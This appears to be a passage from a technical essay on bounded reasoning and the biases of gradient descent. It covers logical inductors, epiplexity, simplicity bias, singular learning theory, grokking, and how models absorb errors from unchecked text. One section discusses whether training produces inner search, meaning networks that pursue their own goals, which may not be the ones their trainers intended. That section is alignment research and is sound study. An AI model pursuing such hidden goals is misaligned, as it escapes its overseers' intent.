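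Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day could be down by $4.50 on day 9, but is ahead by $5 on day 10 and by $50 on day 100. The possible loss never exceeds $4.50 and the gain grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such a market. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm adds more traders each day, combines them into one, and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

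### What follows from the criterion

Many good properties of beliefs follow from this condition, usually because a market without the property would let some trader profit without limit. For example, every price must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents per swing by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The settled prices also obey the ordinary laws of probability.

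The more useful results concern claims that the reasoner can't check yet. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input *n*, the claim is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program for longer than anyone can wait. A logical inductor still learns the pattern. After some finite time, it gives the *n*th claim a probability near 1 by day *n*, even if the proof arrives much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

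When no polynomial-time trader could find a pattern, a logical inductor learns how often each outcome occurs. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict certain far-off digits of pi, the inductor assigns a probability approaching 10% to such a digit being a 7 until it has time to compute the digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning.

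The theorems guarantee that errors become small after some day *N*, but *N* may be enormous. A market could price every sentence absurdly for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, because a trader can earn only a finite amount in that time. A logical inductor's beliefs on a particular day can therefore be ridiculous without refuting the theory, so meeting the criterion doesn't make any particular belief reliable.

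The inductor's confidence in general claims is also limited. In the slow-program example, it becomes nearly certain of each new case but never of the claim that *all* outputs are 0, 1 or 2, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that claim. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a more general result, that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and guarantee growing certainty in every true generalisation as examples accumulate.

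They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. Their criterion is best understood as a minimum standard. It requires a reasoner to eventually stop making any mistake that someone could exploit forever with a modest amount of computation.

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

A logical inductor treats some digits of pi as random because it lacks the time to compute them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They ask how much of a dataset a limited observer can learn as structure and how much will look like noise.

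They imagine describing the data in two parts, first a program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, then whatever extra bits are needed to pick out the actual one. If *X* is the data, |*P*| the length of program *P* in bits, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ the set of programs that run within time limit *T*, the best program is:

$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

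The length of $P^*$ is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is its time-bounded entropy, which measures the unpredictability that remains. Suppose there are only four candidate programs for a dataset of a million bits:

| Program | Length | Bits left to specify | Total | Runs in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all strings as equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | yes |
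| Encodes common patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | yes |
| Encodes rare patterns too | 300,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | yes |
| Simulates the source exactly | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | no |

The second program has the lowest total within the time limit, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. The third program predicts better, but its extra length adds more bits than its better predictions save. If the time limit rose enough for the simulator to run, the epiplexity would drop to 2,000 bits and the entropy to 10,000, even though the data would be the same.

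Pseudorandom strings are an extreme case. A cryptographic generator stretches a short random seed, of perhaps 256 bits, into a string of a million bits that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2<sup>256</sup> seeds to find one that produces the string, and could then describe the string with the generator's short program plus about 256 bits. A limited observer can't run that search. The generator runs quickly, but a program in $\mathcal{P}_T$ must also compute the probability of a given string within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, *n* bits of such output have close to *n* bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

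The first million digits of pi also look patternless, but a short program can print them quickly. An observer with enough time to run that program would find hardly any entropy in the digits and not much structure.

### Learning objects that the rules never mention

Conway's Game of Life shows how a time limit can increase what there is to learn. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, blinking patterns, and "gliders", groups of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps.

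Predicting where a lone glider will be in 4,000 steps by applying the rules means updating the grid 4,000 times. Someone who knows how gliders move can instead shift it 1,000 cells along the diagonal. To predict a crowded grid this way, an observer needs a catalogue of objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions. A program that uses this catalogue is much longer than the rules, but it runs faster. An observer with enough time can just apply the rules, while a limited observer does best by learning concepts that appear nowhere in them.

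Finzi and colleagues define this kind of emergence formally. It occurs when a faster and a slower observer find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but the slower one finds more over many steps, by a margin that grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. Their evidence comes from simpler systems, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours.

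They trained transformers to predict such a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under a rule that produces regular patterns, the loss quickly fell to its minimum. Under a chaotic rule, it didn't fall at all. Under Rule 54, which produces interacting objects, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the intermediate rows. With little training computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best description dropped. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had learned objects and collisions while the step-by-step ones had learned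 the rule itself. This fits the measurements, but description lengths alone can't show what a network has learned. The researchers also expect such a drop to be rare with natural data, where exact simulation would take more computation than anyone has.

A predictor may need more than the source did even without objects like these. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues. In a mathematical version of this, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from random tables that gave the probability of each of eight symbols coming next, given the current one. They showed the network only part of each table. The generating program only had to look up the table, whereas the trained network's loss matched that of a predictor that used the visible part and estimated the rest from the sequence so far. The estimated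 epiplexity was higher than when the network saw the whole table or none of it.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Listing all of a network's parameters would greatly overstate what it had learned, so they estimate its description length from the training run instead. If $Z_i$ is the *i*th training example, $P_i$ the network just before training on it, and $P_M$ the final network, the estimate is:

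$$|P_M| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. For example, suppose the loss is 5 bits per token for the first 1,000 tokens, 3 bits for the next 1,000, and 2 bits for the remaining 8,000. The first 1,000 tokens are each 3 bits above the final loss and the next 1,000 are each 1 bit above it, so the estimate is 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 bits. Random data gives an area near zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data gives a small area because the loss falls almost immediately.

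The estimate is easy to compute from an ordinary training run, but Finzi and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in its justification. First, it subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result needn't be an upper bound on anything. Second, the argument shows at most that a program of about that length exists, not that it runs within the time limit. The area also depends on how well the run was set up. A poorly chosen learning rate could slow the fall in loss and enlarge the area even if the data contained no more structure, so Finzi and colleagues tune the settings to make the total description as short as possible.

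The stricter method trains a second network, the student, on text sampled from the first, and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who has a copy of the student. It has a known running time but takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve estimate. The loss-curve estimate was usually several times larger, but both methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order, so the loss-curve estimate is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how much a network knows.

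Learning more structure doesn't always help with a given task. In one test with chess games, networks that saw the final position before the moves absorbed more structure than networks that saw the moves first. After fine-tuning, they were clearly better at judging who was winning but about equally good at solving puzzles. Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth. An error that recurs predictably throughout a body of text counts as structure, and a shorter description of the text will include it.

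### Combining only a few facts at once

The time limits discussed so far apply to whole computations. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) instead limit each step of reasoning. A person can store any number of facts but combine at most *L* of them at a time. If those facts imply a conclusion that the person has the concepts to express, the person stores it and can use it in later steps.

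In their main example, a Mr. Green must decide whether to take a $400,000 capital gain this year or next. He knows his income in both years and all the tax rules, and together they imply that waiting would save him $5,000. Few people could see this at a glance. The conclusion rests on 11 separate facts, and if *s* is the number of facts needed, the smallest possible number of steps is:

$$\max\left\{1, \left\lceil \frac{s-1}{L-1} \right\rceil\right\}$$

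Each step replaces up to *L* facts with one conclusion, so it shortens the list by at most *L* − 1. Mr. Green needs one step if he can combine 11 facts at a time, three if he can combine five, and ten if he can combine two. This assumes that he has every intermediate concept he might need. With fewer concepts, he may need more steps or never reach the conclusion.

A person who uses only strict deduction can't reach a contradiction from true facts. But Akerlof and colleagues also let people accept a conclusion that fits the facts in mind well enough, which in some cases amounts to Simon's satisficing. If every possible state of the world counts as equally likely, their measure of how well a conclusion φ fits facts *D* can be written as:

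$$\text{fit} = 1 - \frac{\log \Pr(\phi \mid D)}{\log \Pr(\phi)}$$

The fit is 1 if the facts imply the conclusion and 0 if they make no difference to it.

Suppose a buyer can combine two facts and is comparing three suits. Each suit has three ratings from 1 to 3, and its value is their sum.

| | Price | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Suit 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Suit 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

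Looking only at quality, the buyer sees that Suit 1 beats Suit 2 by 3 to 1. That raises the probability that Suit 1 is better overall from 40% to 81%, a fit of 0.77. If the buyer's threshold is 0.77 or lower, they conclude that Suit 1 is better. In the same way, they conclude from price that Suit 2 is better than Suit 3, and from style that Suit 3 is better than Suit 1. The three beliefs can't all be true, and in fact all three are false, because each suit's scores total 6.

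A buyer who goes back over their beliefs can catch this, because two of the beliefs together contradict the third. But suppose there are four suits, and the buyer believes 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. To find the contradiction, the buyer would have to combine three of these beliefs to test the fourth, which this buyer cannot do. In general, a person who can combine up to *L* beliefs at once can always remove a contradiction among up to *L* + 1 beliefs, but a larger one may last forever.

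A logical inductor could not fail this badly in the long run. At most three of those four comparisons can be true, so if their prices kept adding up to more than $3, a trader could sell all four every day and profit.

Akerlof and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment in which 38 people were shown circular preferences in their own choices, and 36 called them mistakes. This result supports the idea that people often don't notice their inconsistencies, but the experiment doesn't measure *L*, and other theories of circular choice might also explain the result.

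### How far trained networks fit these theories

All three theories allow beliefs that would be irrational for an unlimited reasoner. For example, a reasoner may assign a 10% probability to a particular value of a digit it can't compute, or describe a simple system in terms of complicated objects. Logical induction and epiplexity also set a standard for how well a reasoner should do with the computation it has, while Akerlof's model only describes how a limited person might reason.

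Ordinary training pushes a network towards part of that standard. If the network can't predict a digit, giving each of the ten possibilities 10% produces an average loss of 2.30, while putting 90% on one digit and dividing the rest equally produces about 4.06. Gradient descent therefore moves the network towards the actual frequencies rather than a confident guess, at least for digits like those in training.

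A trader can bet against a logical inductor on any sentence in the language, whereas a network's training loss only counts errors on the training examples. The small transformer that learned to add only the last four digits saw no longer sums in training, so its mistakes on them did not add to its loss. A logical inductor that kept accepting the transformer's answers to those sums would eventually lose money to a trader who could add them correctly. A network also stops learning when training stops, and logical induction gives no guarantees about a reasoner that stops on a particular day.

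Epiplexity is closer to practice than the other theories, and it is the only one supported by experiments on trained networks. But it is defined in terms of the best program within the time limit, and the networks that training finds for the experiments may not be the best.

Akerlof's model is about people, and there is no obvious value of *L* for a transformer, which can take in thousands of tokens at once. Still, the language models that look only one digit ahead when adding fail in a similar way, since the information they need is in their input but they don't combine it. Contradictions between a network's answers might go unnoticed for a simpler reason, which is that pretraining scores each prediction against the text and never compares the network's answers across contexts.

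## Which solution gradient descent selects when several fit

Suppose the training data fix the answers to 64 of 128 yes-or-no questions. All 2<sup>64</sup> (about 18 billion billion) ways of answering the other 64 fit the data equally well, and one picked at random gets about half of those 64 right. Trained networks often do far better than that, so training must favor some of the solutions that fit over others.

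### Simple functions take up more room

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If we draw its three parameters at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, about 28% of the draws produce a neuron that always outputs 0. Only 1.5% produce one that outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 1.

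Suppose the training data cover every input except (1, 1), and the right answer for each covered input is no. Both neurons fit the data perfectly. But 95% of the parameter settings that fit compute "always no", so anyone who kept drawing parameters until they fit would usually get that function, whether or not it is right about (1, 1).

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that large networks are also biased towards simple functions. They reasoned that the procedure for turning parameters into a function is nonlinear and can be described briefly (putting the parameters into the network and running it on every input), and that such procedures tend to produce simple outputs far more often than complicated ones.

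Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how much this bias matters by changing its strength. They used ten-layer networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible functions. They measured a function's complexity *K* by how far its table of 128 answers could be compressed. The probability that a network with random parameters computes a function *f* falls off roughly exponentially with complexity:

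$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each one has to halve just to stop complicated functions from dominating. When Mingard and colleagues drew the starting parameters from a bell curve of width 1, the two effects nearly cancelled, and random networks were about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At width 8, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. Even so, complicated functions won by sheer number.

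They then trained both kinds of network to zero error on 64 of the inputs. On simple targets, the width-8 networks made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs than the other kind did. On very complicated targets, both did badly. A learner that picked evenly among the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target. Since both kinds of network fitted the training data perfectly, the difference in their mistakes must come from which solution they reached.

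This bias helps only when the truth is simple in the relevant sense. In the neuron example, "always no" is a very simple function but may be wrong. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of the idea that a preference for simplicity could justify prediction in general, cautions that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions and that the bias of neural networks is one of them. This bias therefore gives no independent reason to believe a network's unchecked answers.

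### Does gradient descent add anything?

The volume explanation treats gradient descent as a fast way of doing what random sampling would do eventually. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used random sampling to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The prediction closely matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs. They also acknowledge that gradient descent may have useful biases of its own.

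A more direct test is to train by guessing, which means drawing random parameters until a network fits the data. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), early experiments found that guessing worked about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. Later results conflicted. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that the experiments with results unfavorable to guessing used at most 32 training examples, while a study that supported the volume explanation used much more data.

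They tested the cases in between using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, far too many to try every setting, so they ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and was penalized for returning to pairs of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The penalty needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each pair of accuracies. With 30, 300 and 600 training images of handwritten digits or clothing, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. Six hundred images is still very few, and the result may not extend to a language model, but it suggests a reasonable compromise in which gradient descent's own bias matters most when data are scarce.

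The volume of the low-loss region around a solution depends strongly on how flat the loss is there. If each of 100 parameters can change twice as much around one solution as around another before the loss rises by a given amount, the first region is 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) times as large. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a type of solution can also be common because it occupies many small regions, so the size of one region doesn't determine how likely training is to reach that type.

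### The price of a better fit

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the trade-off between fit and volume precise. It describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps every parameter setting and gives each a weight according to how well it predicted the data. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so regions with lower free energy carry more weight. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes out Watanabe's approximation, whose main terms are:

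$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss of the region's best solution and λ is its learning coefficient. λ measures how quickly the part of the region with a loss within ε of the best shrinks as ε decreases. The volume of that part scales roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup>, so halving ε divides it by about a million if λ is 20 and by about 10<sup>30</sup> if λ is 100.

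For a loss shaped like an ordinary bowl, λ is half the number of parameters. It is lower when some parameters can change without affecting the function. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the loss *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either *a* or *b* is zero. The settings with zero loss form two crossing lines instead of a point, and λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 that a bowl with two parameters would give. A solution can therefore be simple in this sense even in a network with billions of parameters.

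Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 100, while solution B has a loss of 0.12 and λ = 20.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Greater weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 791 | 258 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,921 | 1,384 | B |
| 100,000 | 11,151 | 12,230 | A |

The two are equal when 0.02*n* = 80 log *n*, which happens near *n* = 43,000. The change is abrupt, because weight depends exponentially on free energy. Only 500 examples past the crossing, A already has thousands of times the weight of B. (The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which would move the crossing somewhat.)

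If the two losses were equal, B would have more weight at every *n*, and its advantage would grow as *n*<sup>80</sup>. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as Bayesian inference favoring simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity. So if two solutions predict all the training text equally well but disagree on a claim that nobody can check, more text of the same kind makes the learner more confident in one of them, although none of that text bears on the claim.

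More data doesn't always lead to a more reliable solution either. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that seeks the shortest total description of its data, much as in the definition of epiplexity. Additional data can rule out a trivial shortcut, but it can also make a complicated cue worth learning when that cue predicts well in the training environment and fails elsewhere. In the paper's partly synthetic tests, neural networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as the best compressor. Solution A in the table would have the same free energy whether it was the intended rule or one of these unreliable cues.

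This account is exact only for Bayesian learning. Gradient descent keeps one parameter setting and moves it a little at a time. If it has settled at B when the data begin to favour A, it may have no downhill path to A, while a Bayesian learner shifts probability from B to A. Levine calls the connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent an open problem.

There is some evidence for a connection. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that gradient descent with added random noise is pulled towards solutions where more parameters can vary freely, and that the pull is much stronger near them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that earlier researchers verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its link to ordinary training conjectural. *Susceptibilities for Neural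 Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains that, in practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of a network's current parameters as a small Bayesian model and estimate λ there. This estimate describes the solution training has reached but doesn't explain why training reached it.

### Short descriptions and cheap computation

A function with simple outputs can be hard to compute, and a short program can take a very long time to run. For example, a program that shuffles a list until it is in order is about the shortest possible sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

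Which solution gradient descent selects affects whether training produces networks that do inner search. Such a network considers many candidate plans, scores them against an objective and acts on the best, so it has something close to an explicit goal, which may not be the one its trainers intended. The influential earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that training tends to produce these networks because hard tasks require complicated behaviour and training is biased towards simple solutions. A search procedure with an objective can generate complicated behaviour from a compact description, whereas storing the right action for every situation takes much more space.

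The online essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that this is the wrong kind of simplicity. Human programmers like short programs because their time is limited. A network has a fixed amount of computation, which the essay puts at perhaps 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications in each. Search would take up some of that computation, which the network could instead use for a better set of direct rules. Gradient descent adjusts parameters to get the best result within the fixed computation, and a shorter description does not improve that result. On this view, gradient descent is more likely to produce a large collection of rules of thumb than a search procedure.

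The essay allows that a network trained on random mazes may have no useful shortcuts, so search could be the best use of its computation. Its argument covers only systems that evaluate many candidates. A network could pursue a goal without searching, much as a thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected to treating search as listing and scoring options. He argued that good general problem solvers examine few complete plans because they break a problem into subproblems and use abstractions and analogies, and that a network could have enough computation to search this way. The essay's author replied that someone who evaluates only a few dozen possibilities isn't searching much. They disagree partly about what counts as search, but Wentworth's point matters under either definition, because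 a general problem solver that takes an objective as input raises the same worry about goals even if it examines few plans.

Another commenter argued that gradient descent should tend to find behaviours with short descriptions, because it starts from random parameters and selects on behaviour, and these behaviours fill more of the parameter space. The author's counterexample was a model consisting of a single square matrix. Some simple behaviours fill more of its parameter space than any one complicated behaviour, but nearly all random matrices are complicated, so the pressure towards short descriptions is negligible. This resembles the result for Mingard's width-8 networks, where each of the simplest functions had an enormous advantage over any one complicated function, but the complicated functions together outweighed them. Networks that start at width 1 have a much stronger bias towards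 simple functions, so the counterexample doesn't show that the pressure is negligible in them.

Mingard's evidence doesn't settle the question of inner search, though, because it concerns how compressible the answers are, and a search procedure and a set of direct rules could give the same answers. The fixed computation budget is also less restrictive for recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new token gets another round of computation that can build on the text so far, so these models can compare plans in writing even if they can't do so within a single round. The essay's argument is therefore stronger for the computation within one token than for a long answer.

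### Generalising first and memorising later

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measures a trade-off between loss and complexity in transformers doing in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. One of the paper's three tasks used *D* urns, each with a different mix of coloured balls. Each training sequence was a series of draws from one urn, and the model had to predict the next ball.

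Two strategies do well. A memorising predictor stores all *D* urns and averages the predictions of those that fit the draws so far. A generalising predictor allows for any mix of colours and bases its predictions on the draws so far. With eight colours, after four reds in 12 draws, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 25%. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training urns but does worse on new ones.

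Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of urns, they generalised at first and then switched to memorising as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a formula for the log odds of memorising over generalising after *N* training steps:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

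Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated these complexities by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Early in training the complexity term dominates. The loss term grows with *N* and may overtake it, as in the free-energy example, although here evidence counts for less as training goes on. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before the switch to the memorising predictor.

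The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula then predicted the transformers' outputs very well, including in conditions they hadn't used for fitting. For a linear regression task, it explained 97% of the variation on average. Networks with wider internal layers memorised more, which corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity. So the bias towards simple solutions varies between networks, and it may be weaker in larger models.

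The experiment suited the theory unusually well because two known strategies accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. But nobody has a list of the strategies a language model might use. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that a program's compressed size may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Newton's law of gravity is a very short description of how planets move, so we might expect a network with a strong bias towards short descriptions to learn it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

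They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The model predicted poorly even after it was trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. The researchers also fine-tuned it on force strengths from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law every time.

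The strange formulas only summarise the transformer's predictions, and nobody found cosines inside the network. The test was also somewhat harsh, because the orbits contained little information about the planets' masses, which the force depends on. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so some error in the forces was probably unavoidable.

The board game Othello avoids that problem as a test, because the moves so far completely determine the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move, and about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal. Yet when the networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When one network was fine-tuned to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

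Next-move training rewards only the information needed to predict the next move, so it puts little pressure on a network to represent the rest of the board. Similarly, a compact law of orbits is shorter to describe than many separate rules, but applying it takes computation, and the transformer may have had a way to predict the next position correctly with less. Excellent predictions alone do not show that a model has acquired the belief a scientist would form from the same data.

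### The order of learning

Since gradient descent moves in small steps, what it learns also depends on where it starts and when it stops. Levine describes a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear parts, for which mathematicians can solve the training process exactly. If it starts in a suitable position, it learns each pattern in the data separately. For a pattern of strength *s*, the amount *a* that the network has learned changes as

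$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where τ sets the time scale. Learning is slow while *a* is near zero, speeds up, and levels off at *s*. Suppose that τ = 1 and *a* starts at 0.001. A pattern of strength 1 reaches half its final level at about time 3.5, and one of strength 0.5 at about 6.2. If training stops at time 4.5, the network has learned 89% of the strong pattern and only 15% of the weak one. The order depends on how strongly each pattern shows up in the data, regardless of which would be more useful later.

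The random start also affects which solution a network learns, even when the final training loss is the same. Small networks that learn addition on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2) often represent numbers as waves of several frequencies. Levine notes that networks trained on tasks of this type use different subsets of the available components depending on their random start.

Clock addition is also the standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs badly on held-out sums until much later, when it suddenly improves. The training loss is already low by then, so a developer tracking only that loss would see almost no change. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* treats the improvement as a move between regions with different free energies. If memorising and the general rule fit equally well, training selects the general rule when its λ is lower.

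But grokking also shows that gradient descent can spend a long time at a solution the theory disfavours, since a Bayesian learner would have given the general rule more weight without first settling on memorisation. Once the network has memorised the training data, the ordinary gradient is tiny, so something else has to move the parameters, such as noise in the updates or weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), how far free energy can predict when a network will grok is still a research question.

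In the urn experiments, models shifted in the opposite direction, from generalising to memorising. Memorising gave a lower loss, and each new batch from the same urns added to the evidence for it. In clock addition, both solutions can fit the training sums perfectly, so further passes over those sums don't favour memorising. Longer training can therefore make a network more general or less so, depending on whether the narrower solution fits the training data better.

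### Whether gradient descent satisfices

Gradient descent somewhat resembles a satisficer because its push fades as the error falls. In the one-parameter toy model, the gradient shrinks from −8 at *w* = 2 to −0.8 at *w* = 2.9. For a language model, the push to raise the right token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The push at *p* = 0.99 is one-fiftieth of the push at *p* = 0.5. Once a network has reached one good solution, little pushes it toward another, even a better one.

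However, the push is zero only when *p* is 1, so the procedure has no threshold at which a prediction counts as good enough. GRPO's reward signal vanishes when all the sampled answers pass, but it also vanishes when they all fail, whereas a satisficer who had found only failures would keep searching or lower the standard. If seven of eight answers pass, GRPO still makes those seven more probable. The group's average rises as the model improves, a little like an aspiration level that adjusts to experience, but unlike an aspiration level, it never makes an answer acceptable in itself.

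Simon's chooser also examines options and accepts or rejects them, whereas gradient descent never produces two finished networks to compare. GRPO compares finished answers, but it uses the comparison to adjust a single network. Gradient descent is more accurately described as local improvement, with an outcome that depends on the starting point, the path and the volume of the nearby solutions.

A developer can satisfice in Simon's full sense by setting a target score as the aspiration level and releasing the first version of the model that reaches it. If the score doesn't distinguish a memorising network from one about to grok, when the developer stops training determines which one people get to use.

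## What models come to believe from text that nobody checked

In pretraining, gradient descent fits the model only to text, most of which nobody has checked. Suppose 1,000 web pages mention the year a small bridge opened, and 300 give the true year, 1913, while 700 give 1931. A model that assigns 30% to 1913 and 70% to 1931 has an average loss of 0.61 on these pages, while a model that is 99% sure of the true year has an average loss of 3.23, so training pushes the second model towards the popular error. For any question that comes up repeatedly, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the text.

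True claims can still have an advantage. People who know the answer give the same one, while people who don't may make different mistakes. If the 700 mistaken pages give seven different years, 100 pages each, 1913 is the most common answer, and a model that only copies frequencies will rank it first even though 70% of the pages are wrong. True claims also tend to be consistent with other text, so what a model has learned elsewhere may help it predict them. Some sources are right more often than others, and a model could learn to recognise which ones.

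### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training makes models favour correct answers more than the frequency of those answers would predict. The experiments used small transformers trained on text in which each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

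Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which misleads when the error can take several forms. Suppose the wrong half of the text divides equally among four errors. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct answer wins every comparison by four to one, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

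$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%, as expected for a model without a preference. The actual problems had 12 possible random errors on average. Each figure below is a mean over four random starts.

| Parameters | Random errors, all summed | Random errors, only the one in the text | One false rule | One false rule, equal lengths |
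|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 59.0% of the probability when compared with random errors, nine points more than copying the frequencies in the training text would give. That advantage triples when only the part of the text containing the error is counted. A second set of problems, from a different generator, gave 59.4%. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, copying the frequencies would give 20%. Two 86-million-parameter models averaged 36%, or 31% when all the solutions had the same length.

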